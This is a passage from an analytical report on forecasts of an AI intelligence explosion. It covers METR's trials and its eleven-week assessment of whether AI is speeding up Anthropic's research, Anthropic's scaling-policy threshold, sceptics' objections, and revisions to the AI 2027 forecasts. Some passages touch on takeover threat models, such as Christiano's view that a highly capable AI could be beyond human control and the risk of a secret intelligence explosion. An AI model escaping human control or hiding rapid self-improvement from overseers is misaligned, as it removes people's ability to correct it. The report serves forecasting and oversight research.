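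More important for an intelligence explosion, progress changed speed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a jump. When researchers found a new family of superconductors in the 1980s, the record temperature jumped and then rose by 5.7 degrees a year, compared with 0.41 before. Grace calls the pattern a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a sudden advance in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards rather than a return to the old trend.

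### How much progress could fit into a year

Forecasts of an intelligence explosion give its size in years of AI progress at the recent pace. Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that, once AI can do all AI research, more than three years of progress would happen in less than one year. They put the chance of more than ten years of progress in less than one year at about 20%.

These years include progress from additional chips, which would not be available in a software explosion. If software efficiency doubles twice a year and software accounts for half of all progress, effective compute doubles about four times a year, so three years of progress is 12 doublings. To achieve 12 doublings in one year on the same chips, software has to improve six times as fast as it does now. For ten years of progress in one year, it has to improve twenty times as fast.

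AI 2027's central forecast may be much closer to Davidson and Houlden's than its much larger figures suggest. Its central estimates for the three gaps between a superhuman coder and superintelligence add up to 118 years of human work, which the AI systems complete in about a year. But the 118 years assume a fixed staff and a fixed supply of chips, and real companies have been expanding both. OpenAI's research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year from 2022 to 2025. At that rate, people would do 118 years' worth of work in a little over four years. This calculation overstates how fast human researchers would progress, because it ignores duplicated effort and assumes that the company could keep growing.

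Fitting ten years of AI progress into one would be a nine-year discontinuity by AI Impacts' measure, slightly too small for the group to count. This result reflects how fast AI was already advancing more than how disruptive the change would be. Ten years is a lot of progress at that pace, since the most celebrated achievement in AI in 2016 was a program that played Go.

Davidson's earlier report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, assumes that there will be no single jump in AI progress. It models takeoff as continuous progress at a changing speed, and assumes that developers reach human-level AI by improving and scaling up current methods rather than by finding a new paradigm. Its estimates can therefore help in judging how fast continuous progress might be, but they can't show that progress will be continuous.

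### The ceiling on software efficiency

The possible size of the explosion depends on how much software can improve before the chips limit it. Epoch AI's GATE model caps software efficiency at 10,000 times today's level, while Davidson puts the limit at about a trillion times.

A 10,000-fold ceiling allows about 13 doublings, or a little over three years of AI progress at today's combined pace of four doublings a year. A trillion-fold ceiling allows about 40 doublings, or ten years of progress. If GATE's ceiling is right, an explosion could not produce ten years of progress unless the company also got more chips, however high the returns to research effort were.

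The ceiling also affects how long progress keeps accelerating. Davidson and Houlden assume that the returns to research effort, *r*, fall steadily with each doubling. Suppose *r* starts at 1.2, their median, and reaches zero at the ceiling. With GATE's limit, *r* drops below 1 after about two doublings, and progress peaks at about 1.2 times its speed just after full automation. With a limit of a trillion, progress accelerates for nearly seven doublings but peaks at only about 1.5 times that initial speed. At these values, most of the speed comes from automating the research rather than from the acceleration afterward.

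But if *r* starts at 3.6, the top of Davidson and Houlden's range, progress accelerates for nearly ten doublings even with GATE's ceiling, and ends up roughly thirty times as fast as it was just after automation. A low ceiling limits the total improvement but still allows a short burst of very fast progress.

Nobody has good evidence about where the ceiling is. In interviews, Davidson asked people to guess how far AI could improve beyond the efficiency of the human brain, and he had others review the results. In comments on Davidson and Houlden's paper, he called these estimates especially speculative and accepted that the simulations should have used a much wider range, which would have made very dramatic explosions more likely. A wider range would presumably also make it more likely that progress soon fizzles out.

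The explosion could continue after software reaches its ceiling. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, distinguishes the software loop from two others, one in which AI designs better chips and one in which AI builds more of them. Those loops have their own physical limits and need factories, so they would start more slowly. But superhuman engineers might begin working on them long before software stopped improving.

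### Thorstad's case against the singularity hypothesis

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks that believers in an intelligence explosion have not met the burden of proof. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), he considers the claim that self-improving AI would keep accelerating until it was far more intelligent than people. He argues that such a strong claim needs strong evidence, and he doubts it because good ideas get harder to find, any step that can't speed up becomes a bottleneck, and physical resources are limited.

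He adds that performance often improves much more slowly than the inputs behind it. In chess, for instance, exponential growth in computing power has brought roughly linear growth in playing strength.

Researchers have since tried to quantify most of these objections by estimating the elasticity of substitution, the share of automated tasks and *r*. The results allow for an explosion but do not show that one would happen, so Thorstad's point about the burden of proof still partly holds.

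His argument about chess is weaker, because whether growth is linear depends on the scale. Each additional 400 rating points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, so steady growth in ratings is exponential growth in the odds. The feedback loop depends on how much more research a better system can do, which a chess rating doesn't measure.

Thorstad also argues against a stronger claim than AI 2027 depends on. If progress accelerated for a dozen doublings and then stalled, he would be right that the acceleration could not continue, but the result might still be AI that outperforms every human researcher, developed within a year or two.

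### Erdil and Barnett on broad automation

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who both worked at Epoch AI, argued in *Most AI Value Will Come from Broad Automation, Not from R&D* (2025) that most of the value of AI would come from automating ordinary work throughout the economy, because research and development accounts for a fairly small part of economic growth. They also argued that research takes many skills besides abstract reasoning, so by the time AI could do all of a researcher's job, it could also do a large share of other jobs, and the world would already look very different.

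The first point is about where the value comes from, so it doesn't count against a feedback loop in AI research. A company may automate its own research first, even if the total market for that work is small, because the research makes its next product better. The second point does conflict with AI 2027, where researchers lose their jobs before most other people. Chan and colleagues give some reasons to expect that order: AI research is mostly digital, has many clear measures of success, and happens at companies with unmatched data on how their own staff work.

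Erdil, who is now at Google DeepMind, still has doubts, but in a conversation with Kokotajlo published on November 27, 2026, he put the chance of a software-only explosion in the next three years at 10% to 20%. He had in mind something like ten years of progress in six months. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that the two agreed on much more than Patel had expected, including that either probability is high enough to need a serious plan.

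Erdil's number is not far from Davidson and Houlden's 20% chance of ten years of progress in less than one year. Their estimate is conditional on AI having already automated all AI research, while his also accounts for the chance that this doesn't happen in time. So Erdil, though a sceptic, is no more cautious than Davidson and Houlden about the size of an explosion. He disagrees more with Kokotajlo about what happens if there is no explosion. Erdil's median date for full automation of work is 2040.

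### How quickly the rest of the world would change

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, focus on AI's effects outside the laboratory. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing new AI methods, developing useful products and adopting them. Adoption is slow because people and organisations have to change how they work. Factories had access to electric power for decades before it raised their productivity much, since owners first had to redesign buildings and production around it. In risky fields such as medicine, safety requirements slow adoption further. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades, even if the methods improve quickly.

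This doesn't stop the feedback loop in AI 2027, because the company that develops automated AI research is also its first user. OpenBrain can use Agent-3 to work on Agent-4 without waiting for hospitals or factories to change how they operate. The argument applies to what happens afterwards. The philosopher Dan Williams likewise separates the claims that AI will soon improve itself, that this will produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will quickly transform the world. Williams notes in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026) that electricity and the internet took decades to change how people live. A reader can accept the first two claims and still expect the transformation to take much longer than it does in AI 2027.

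Chan and colleagues think that even AI that surpasses people at everything would have to wait for experiments, build supply chains for unusual materials and comply with regulations. But they expect the delays to be uneven, so slow adoption could hold back a defence more than an attack. For example, AI could help design both a virus and a vaccine. The virus would spread by itself, while people would have to manufacture the vaccine and give it to each patient.

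Christiano told Patel that an AI trained entirely inside a data centre could still be so capable that people would have very little chance of competing with it or controlling it. If so, slow adoption by ordinary businesses would offer little protection. His claim depends on whether skills learned in simulations and on computers carry over to physical and political tasks, and there is little evidence on that for systems more capable than today's.

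Patel accepts part of the case for slow adoption. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he says that current models' poor ability to learn on the job makes them less productive, and that people who expect GPT-6 to automate all white-collar work misunderstand what those jobs involve. He still expects superintelligence by 2030.

Narayanan and Kapoor met several of AI 2027's authors to work out what they agreed on, and the two groups published the result in the magazine *Asterisk* in November 2025. They agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until developers built something much more capable, which they called strong AGI. They also agreed that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if companies developed and deployed it in the near future. They disagreed mainly about whether companies would do so that soon. Both groups thought that a secret intelligence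 explosion would be bad and that governments should watch for one.

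## Measurements of how much AI is speeding up AI research

Governments can't watch for a secret intelligence explosion unless somebody measures how much AI already speeds up AI research. Measuring this is difficult because AI can have different effects on how quickly a programmer finishes a task, how much useful work a researcher gets done, and how fast a company's models improve. The cleanest experiments are on programming tasks, but the feedback loop that would drive an explosion depends on how fast the models improve.

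### Randomised trials with programmers

In the first half of 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed real tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%; METR, 2026). The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster.

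Those numbers are from tools of early 2025, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and are now mainly of historical interest. In August 2025, METR began a second trial with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new developers took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group's speed.

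METR thinks the second trial missed much of the benefit of AI, because the developers and tasks that AI helps most were the most likely to be left out. More developers refused to do half their work without AI, at least for $50 an hour, a third of what the first trial paid. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it.

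Suppose a developer has ten 20-hour tasks, and AI cuts nine of them to 19 hours each and the tenth to two hours. AI saves 13.5% of the developer's time, but METR would measure a saving of only 5% if the developer left the tenth task out of its study.

AI agents also made the timing less reliable, because developers often worked on something else while an agent ran and found it hard to say how long a task had taken. METR concluded that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that its data were very weak evidence of the size of the increase.

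### Why self-reports mislead

Surveys avoid these problems because nobody has to give up AI to answer one. But the developers in the first trial were wrong about AI's effect on their speed by about 40 percentage points. To answer correctly, people have to compare their work with what they would have done without AI, which they never see.

From February to April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers, academics and company founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the medians were only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question.

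The gap exists partly because AI changes which tasks people do. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build a dashboard that isn't very important to the project. If the dashboard would take ten hours by hand and takes one with AI, the researcher can honestly report a tenfold speed-up. But without AI, the researcher would have skipped the dashboard and spent the hour on something else. If the dashboard is worth as much as two hours of ordinary work, AI has only doubled the value of the hour spent on it.

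Even the answers about value are probably too high. METR's staff, who know about the first trial, gave lower estimates than any other group. Seven respondents reported at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR found public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the increase. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and keen users of AI may have been more likely to do so.

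Anthropic has used quicker polls of its staff. In March 2026, staff typically said that Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's strongest model, multiplied their output by four. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says that, taken literally, this would make AI as useful to Anthropic as having its technical staff work without AI but four times as fast at everything, including meetings, thinking and writing. The post calls it very unlikely that Anthropic's AI was that useful.

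By October, Anthropic's staff said that its most capable internal model made them about 12 times as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that this figure was an average from informal polls in which people voted with emoji, and that METR treated it as very loose evidence.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

By then, METR had examined Anthropic much more closely. From August 12 to October 29, a METR team equal to about two and a half full-time people studied whether AI was speeding up the company's research. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. The data covered unreleased models, but METR did not ask to try them and Anthropic did not offer.

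Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR called this estimate highly uncertain and would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

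Most of the evidence that METR could publish concerns Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI). Individual benchmarks are poor measures of long-term progress, because early models score near zero on them and later models score near 100%. The index, which Epoch AI designed, combines many benchmarks on one scale, using a method from educational testing. It assigns an ability to each model and a difficulty to each benchmark, choosing the values that best fit all the scores together:

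expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s* × (ability − difficulty)))

*s* describes how sharply a benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. If *s* is 1, a model scores 50% when its ability equals the benchmark's difficulty, 73% when its ability is one point higher, and 98% when it is four points higher. Two models tested on different benchmarks can still be compared through other models tested on both.

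A model that scores 98% on a benchmark can become much more capable without its score changing noticeably. The index therefore needs benchmarks that are hard enough for the newest models, and METR notes that Anthropic's are increasingly saturated.

METR found that Anthropic's scores on the index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. dprkay (2026) replotted METR's graph in the LessWrong thread *dprkay's Shortform* and estimated the new trend at about 29 points a year, which implies about 15 points a year before October 2025.

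The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Changing the assumptions about how difficulty is distributed among tasks gives estimates from 1.1, which would mean that progress has hardly accelerated, to 2.9. METR says that most of these alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well.

The estimated increase in the growth rate also depends on where the trend changes. Anthropic fitted a similar trend in April, with a single change of slope. The growth rate rose 1.9-fold if the change came with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, but 4.3-fold if it came with Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

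When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks that factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but that AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026. Its guess is about 80%, with substantial uncertainty.

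Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI contributed. Brinsa reports that one researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. Another thought that hiring was probably the biggest cause. Dprkay counts two researchers who mention hiring among the eleven METR quotes, and notes that a third preferred an explanation that Anthropic redacted, labelled only as a "non-AI factor".

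Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment. It removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, other intermediate measures, and details of possible bottlenecks. METR's finding that there is no obvious bottleneck is therefore especially hard to check.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to speed up their research. That is a plausible reason for secrecy, and it suggests that the missing evidence includes specific methods that work. But this evidence may not be decisive, since METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

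METR took no payment from Anthropic except free use of its models for the work. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between safety and capabilities, but Anthropic dropped this part midway through, before METR had reached a conclusion.

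### Cotra's estimate of labour uplift

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026) calculates the required speedup in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

Cotra takes "overall capabilities" to mean effective compute and assumes that training compute keeps growing at its old rate, so all the extra progress has to come from software. If software used to account for a share *s* of progress, it has to improve 1 + 1/*s* times as fast as before to double the overall rate of progress. That is 3 times as fast if the share was half and 2.5 times if it was two thirds.

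Cotra estimates that AI has made software progress 2 to 3 times as fast, a range that reflects uncertainty about both the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it. METR's guess that AI caused 80% of the acceleration fits this range. If the pace of AI progress doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI made software progress 2.6 times as fast, assuming software's share of AI progress was half, or 2.2 times as fast, assuming it was two thirds.

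The next assumption is that labour and experiment compute matter equally for software progress and combine in a Cobb-Douglas function. The rate of software progress is then proportional to the square root of labour, so making it 2 to 3 times as fast requires a labour uplift of 4 to 9. The table shows how the required uplift changes under other assumptions, if experiment compute grows no faster than before.

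| Weight on labour | Elasticity (σ) | Uplift for twice the software progress | Uplift for three times the software progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (Cotra) | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| 0.55 | 1 | 3.5 | 7.4 |
| 0.33 | 1 | 8 | 27 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 4.5 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Impossible | Impossible |

The last row makes METR's assessment somewhat relevant to the dispute about compute. With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, no amount of labour could double software progress. If AI labour has doubled it at Anthropic, the elasticity must be above 0.5 or labour must have more weight. But the assessment can't rule out a ceiling of 10 or 30, because doubling or tripling progress is too small an uplift to reveal one.

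Cotra's last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. The usual growth in staff and chips is enough to maintain the old pace, but a faster pace uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI has to provide more and more uplift to sustain it. Cotra thinks the uplift needed after several months of faster progress may be about 10, though it could be substantially more or less.

In the model of diminishing returns, the uplift needed to maintain a faster pace grows as software improves. Suppose software efficiency normally doubles every six months and now improves 2.5 times as fast. Research effort grows with the square root of labour, so this takes an initial uplift of 6.25. After four months, software is one doubling ahead of its old trend. If the returns to research effort, *r*, are 2 (taking λ as 1), maintaining the new pace then requires 1.41 times as much research effort, so the uplift has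 to double to 12.5. If *r* is 1.2, it has to reach about 20.

Cotra compares an uplift of 10 to a bubble in which researchers experience ten days for every day outside. They would think, read, type and talk ten times as fast, but their experiments would run no faster. This isn't the same as turning each researcher into a team of ten, because ten people usually get less done than one person with ten times as long.

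Cotra points out that such a large uplift fits the figure of about 12 that Anthropic's staff gave. But that figure comes from emoji polls about how fast people feel they work, and people have overestimated this before. Kwa estimated in July that coding agents alone gave Anthropic's researchers an uplift of about 2.5. Better models and help with other tasks have presumably raised it since, but reaching 10 by October would have required a fourfold increase within a few months.

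Estimates of how much uplift would double the pace also differ widely. Kwa estimates 3.5, partly because his calculation has no separate step for training compute. Anthropic estimated in April that doubling the pace would take an uplift of about 40, roughly ten times what it observed then.

Cotra infers the speed of researchers from the speed of progress. Someone who doubts that researchers work ten times as fast could instead conclude that progress has not doubled, that AI is not the main cause, or that labour matters more than Cotra assumes. More direct evidence of researchers' output would help decide between these explanations, but much of what METR saw is redacted.

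Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR measured one change in speed, which isn't enough to show whether the acceleration will compound.

### Anthropic's "dramatic acceleration" threshold

Anthropic has committed itself to watching for this kind of speed-up. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safety measures it will take as its models become more capable. By Cotra's account, the version in force since July 2026 defines "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" by two conditions:

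- Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research.
- The increase is plausibly due to AI automating that research, rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

In early November, Anthropic said in the documents for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Based on the policy and METR's assessment, Cotra thinks the company has already crossed it.

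Whether this meets the policy's conditions depends on how strictly one reads them. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, which may be faster than progress overall. It compared the recent pace with the average since March 2024, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate. METR also says that an unusually slow period before late 2025 could make the acceleration look larger than it is. If AI caused 80% of the increase to 1.9 times the old pace, AI alone would have raised the pace to only about 1.7 times, although the whole increase could still count under a loose reading of the word "plausibly".

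Anthropic's public and private statements also differed. Its public risk report in August described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. Brinsa reports that the private version had a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

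METR has reviewed the section on automated research in two of Anthropic's risk reports. In May, METR (2026) agreed with the February report that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. The report relied on a staff survey that METR criticised for its small sample and question framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's more basic objection was that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of AI speeding up research substantially before automating all of it.

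METR agreed with the February conclusion only because other evidence had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. Based on the report alone, it would probably have disagreed.

The second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), followed the eleven weeks at Anthropic. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A company could therefore cross such a threshold months before outsiders can tell. Neither review is a general judgement that Anthropic's models are safe, because a model can be dangerous for reasons other than research speed.

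### Larger models, reasoning training and benchmark effects

The most obvious rival explanation is that Anthropic built a larger model. Mythos Preview was much more capable than the models before it. A one-off jump in capability would raise the average rate of progress for a while even if the underlying pace had not changed.

Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the scores of Anthropic's public models are compatible with a jump at Mythos and no other change. He argues that the unreleased models' scores rule this out because they keep rising along the steeper line. Adding these models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7, which Anthropic had published with an earlier model, to 1.9.

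Dprkay combines the two explanations. A jump at Mythos followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before fits METR's graph quite well, and allowing ten weeks for researchers to learn to use the new model raises the estimate to 1.69. Dprkay suspects that the acceleration was about 1.5-fold for much of 2026 and has only recently reached twofold, but accepts that the whole pattern could be noise.

METR's finding about training compute makes a pure jump less likely but doesn't rule one out. Compute could have grown at its usual rate on average while Anthropic used an unusually large share of it for Mythos and less for the smaller Opus models. Dprkay raises a similar possibility, because it is otherwise hard to explain why Opus 4.7 was so much weaker than Mythos Preview, which came out shortly before it.

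*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, offers a different explanation. OpenAI's progress on the public index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company began using large-scale reinforcement learning to train models to reason. Coding agents were too weak then to have caused the speedup. Anthropic's progress also roughly doubled in speed, but not until late 2025.

Each company has therefore had one acceleration of about the same size, at different times. Anthropic may have got the benefits of reasoning training later. This would explain why METR's estimate is lower when it includes all developers, since the other developers' models had already sped up during the earlier period. If AI assistance were the main cause of Anthropic's acceleration, it is unclear why nostalgebraist sees no second acceleration in OpenAI's scores, since OpenAI's researchers also use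 coding agents heavily.

METR's view is partly compatible with this, because METR also attributes much of the change in late 2025 to something other than AI. But METR explains differently why progress is still fast a year later. Reasoning training could produce a steeper line that then stays straight, while growing help from AI should make the line keep getting steeper. Epoch AI's test for acceleration compares both kinds of shape, including a line with a single break and several smooth curves. Anthropic's data probably can't distinguish them, because it has only one year of noisy scores since the break.

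Adding companies' figures together can also create the appearance of acceleration. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives the example of leading AI companies' combined revenue, which grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing 8-fold a year in early 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year throughout and Anthropic's about 10-fold, so combined growth sped up largely because Anthropic became a bigger part of the total.

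Suppose one company has revenue of 90 and grows 3.5-fold each year, while another has 10 and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year and 5.1-fold in the second, although neither company has sped up. METR's main estimate avoids this false acceleration because it covers only Anthropic, but a trend in the best available model can show it whenever a faster-growing company takes the lead.

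Benchmarks could also distort the result. Companies train their models partly to do well on benchmark-style tasks, and if Anthropic has done more of this since 2025, its scores would rise faster than its models' usefulness. METR suggests that Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, which is some evidence against this, but it compares companies rather than tracking changes over time. Dprkay adds that people design new benchmarks in response to the latest models, which may make the index's trend straighter and hide real changes of pace.

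### Evidence from everyday research work

Naam compared benchmarks with internal records from OpenAI and Google, and doubts that benchmark trends describe real research at all. From June to October 2026, the length of tasks AI could complete at OpenAI with 80% reliability grew much more slowly than benchmark extrapolations predicted, so the already large gap between benchmarks and real work was widening.

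This is a good reason not to treat a doubling on the AECI as a doubling in useful ability, but it is weaker evidence against the acceleration itself. Detecting an acceleration requires knowing the earlier pace, which a few months of company records can't show. AI could also speed up research substantially while remaining unreliable on long tasks, if researchers give it many short ones. Naam discusses the objection that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, but he can't easily test it because Anthropic has published less detailed data. He calls Anthropic's redactions irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress soon.

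AI companies have started to publish their models' pretraining loss, a measure that does not depend on benchmarks. It shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning teaches it to solve problems and act as an assistant. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss trend in November 2026 and suggested that companies use it to set limits on their own progress. Anthropic's chief science officer responded in December with his company's equivalent curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026).

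Loss has fallen over time at both companies. The measure leaves out reinforcement learning, so comparing it with the capability index could help test nostalgebraist's explanation. If Anthropic's index scores began rising faster while its loss stayed on its old trend, the extra progress would probably have come from the later stages of training. But AI may have helped researchers improve those stages too, so the comparison wouldn't show how much of the acceleration AI caused.

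## How the forecasts have changed and how they compare with events

In November 2026, AI 2027 moved its forecast dates much earlier because of METR's assessment of Anthropic. For most of 2025 it had been moving them later, largely because of faults found in its own model. The changes therefore reflect lessons about the forecasting method as well as about AI.

### Extrapolating time horizons to a superhuman coder

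AI 2027's timelines supplement had two methods of dating the superhuman coder (SC). The simpler one extended METR's time horizons. It started with the length of the longest tasks that AI could complete with 80% reliability, and how quickly that length was doubling. It combined this trend with a guess at how long the horizon would have to be before AI could do all the coding in AI research. The number of doublings needed to reach that horizon gave a date, which the supplement moved earlier to allow for AI speeding up research along the way.

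The date depends heavily on whether growth is exponential, with every doubling taking equally long, or superexponential, with each doubling taking less time than the last. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the team's account of the model that replaced this one, reports that with every other input at its median, the superexponential version put the SC in January 2027 and the exponential version put it in September 2028.

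The authors preferred the superexponential curve because they expect AI to eventually beat people at tasks of every length. Such a system would have an infinite time horizon, which an exponential curve never reaches. This is a good reason to expect the curve to bend upwards at some point, but we can't infer from it when or how sharply it will bend.

### titotal's critique and the corrections

In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), a critic writing as titotal objected to the assumption of a superexponential curve, arguing in part that it makes the forecast depend only weakly on data.

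If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months. The table compares this curve with steady four-month doublings, for different starting horizons and different guesses about what an SC requires.

| Horizon today | Horizon needed | Months with steady doublings | Months if each doubling is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
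| 15 minutes | 1 working month | 38 | 25 |
| 15 seconds | 1 working month | 61 | 32 |
| 15 minutes | 10 working years | 65 | 33 |
| 15 seconds | 10 working years | 89 | 36 |

If METR had overestimated AI's time horizon by a factor of 60, the date in the superexponential forecast would be only about seven months later. Raising the required horizon from a month of work to ten years would add about eight months. The forecast depends on the length of the first doubling, which METR's data help to estimate, and on the assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, for which the data provide much less evidence.

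Most of the critique predates the updated model that Lifland released on June 8, 2025. titotal thought the update met some of the objections but that most still applied. Part of the later argument was about how much AI was already speeding up research. *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* defended the starting multiplier of 1.1 as close to the result of comparing current tools with almost no AI assistance.

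They did find mistakes in how the multiplier grew from there. A bug overstated how much AI sped up research in the years before the superhuman coder (SC). The model also left out diminishing returns, so if AI doubled the pace of software research, the pace stayed doubled forever, even as the easy ideas ran out.

AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) reports that Lifland's median forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI) moved from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025, because of the corrected model and METR's trial in which AI slowed programmers down. He had never fully trusted the model, which gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for the SC, depending on the method, when his own was 2030.

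### The December 2025 model

In December 2025 the team replaced the whole calculation with the AI Futures Model, which simulates AI progress from today's systems to superintelligence. Its first milestone is the automated coder (AC). A company has an AC when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. An AC is somewhat easier to reach than the superhuman coder (SC), which must also be much faster than the best human coder.

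With Lifland's median inputs, the new model forecast the SC for December 2031, five years later than the old superexponential version did. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* divides the delay roughly as follows.

| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before the SC arrives | 2 years |
| Computing power and research staff grow more slowly | 1 year |
| Experiments need computing power as well as labour | 1 year |
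| New estimates of other inputs, mostly about time horizons | 1 year |

Only 0.6 years of this change came from observed AI progress, because the 80% time horizon had grown more slowly than expected. Almost all the rest came from changes to the model and its assumptions. Newspapers that described the team as delaying its prediction missed this, and several exaggerated the change by comparing the old most likely year with the new median.

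The new model also made a fast takeoff less likely. With median inputs, and with better research taste as the only source of improvement, each doubling of AI's research speed-up takes 20% longer than the last, whereas in the AI 2027 takeoff model each took about 30% less time. Better research taste alone is still enough to make each doubling come sooner than the last in 38% of the simulations. In the new model the company can also keep adding chips, so AI is less likely to get stuck short of superintelligence if the software loop is weak.

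Kokotajlo was uneasy about the result. He felt that the AC was at most five years away, and expected roughly the events of AI 2027, perhaps a year or two later than forecast. But he thought his intuition was probably wrong, and put his median a year later than the model's.

### Grading the scenario

AI 2027 gives dates and numbers, so it can also be compared directly with events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote AI 2027, scored the pace of each measurable prediction. A pace of 1 means that events moved as fast as predicted, and a pace of 0.5 means that they moved half as fast. After averaging the scores by category, Lifland and Kokotajlo concluded in February that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace.

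Their averages across categories ranged from 58% to 66%. Averaging the individual predictions instead gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but they considered this a worse indicator. By July, new data had raised their headline figure to about 75%, and in August they put it at 70% to 90%.

The results also differ a lot between categories:

- AI 2027 predicted that AI would score 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults to repair. The best score was 74.5%, up from 72% when the authors made the prediction.
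- OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, compared with a prediction of $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months late.
- Computing power grew mostly as predicted, although the authors doubted that anyone had done a training run substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025.
- AI was speeding up research much less than predicted, mainly because the authors had lowered their estimate of how much it helped in early 2025.

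Progress on time horizons was 1.04 times as fast as a central trajectory from the original model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve on a graph the team had shared, which contained an error. Anyone who judged the forecast by that graph would have thought it was wrong, even though the original model's prediction was almost exactly right.

Second Thoughts criticised the headline figure for combining measures of AI's real usefulness with benchmark scores and datacentre construction. The team itself estimated that AI's boost to research had reached only 17% of what AI 2027 predicted. This objection is serious because the scenario's later events depend far more on that boost than on OpenAI's valuation. A reply to the post noted that the leading companies' revenue had since risen above the prediction, but revenue doesn't measure research speed either.

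AI 2027's descriptions of 2025 held up better than its numbers. It predicted that AI agents would look impressive in demonstrations but often fail in use and not find a mass market, while coding agents would begin to change programmers' work. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside review that autumn, estimated that events were about one month behind the scenario. But these were the nearest-term predictions, so they were the easiest to get right.

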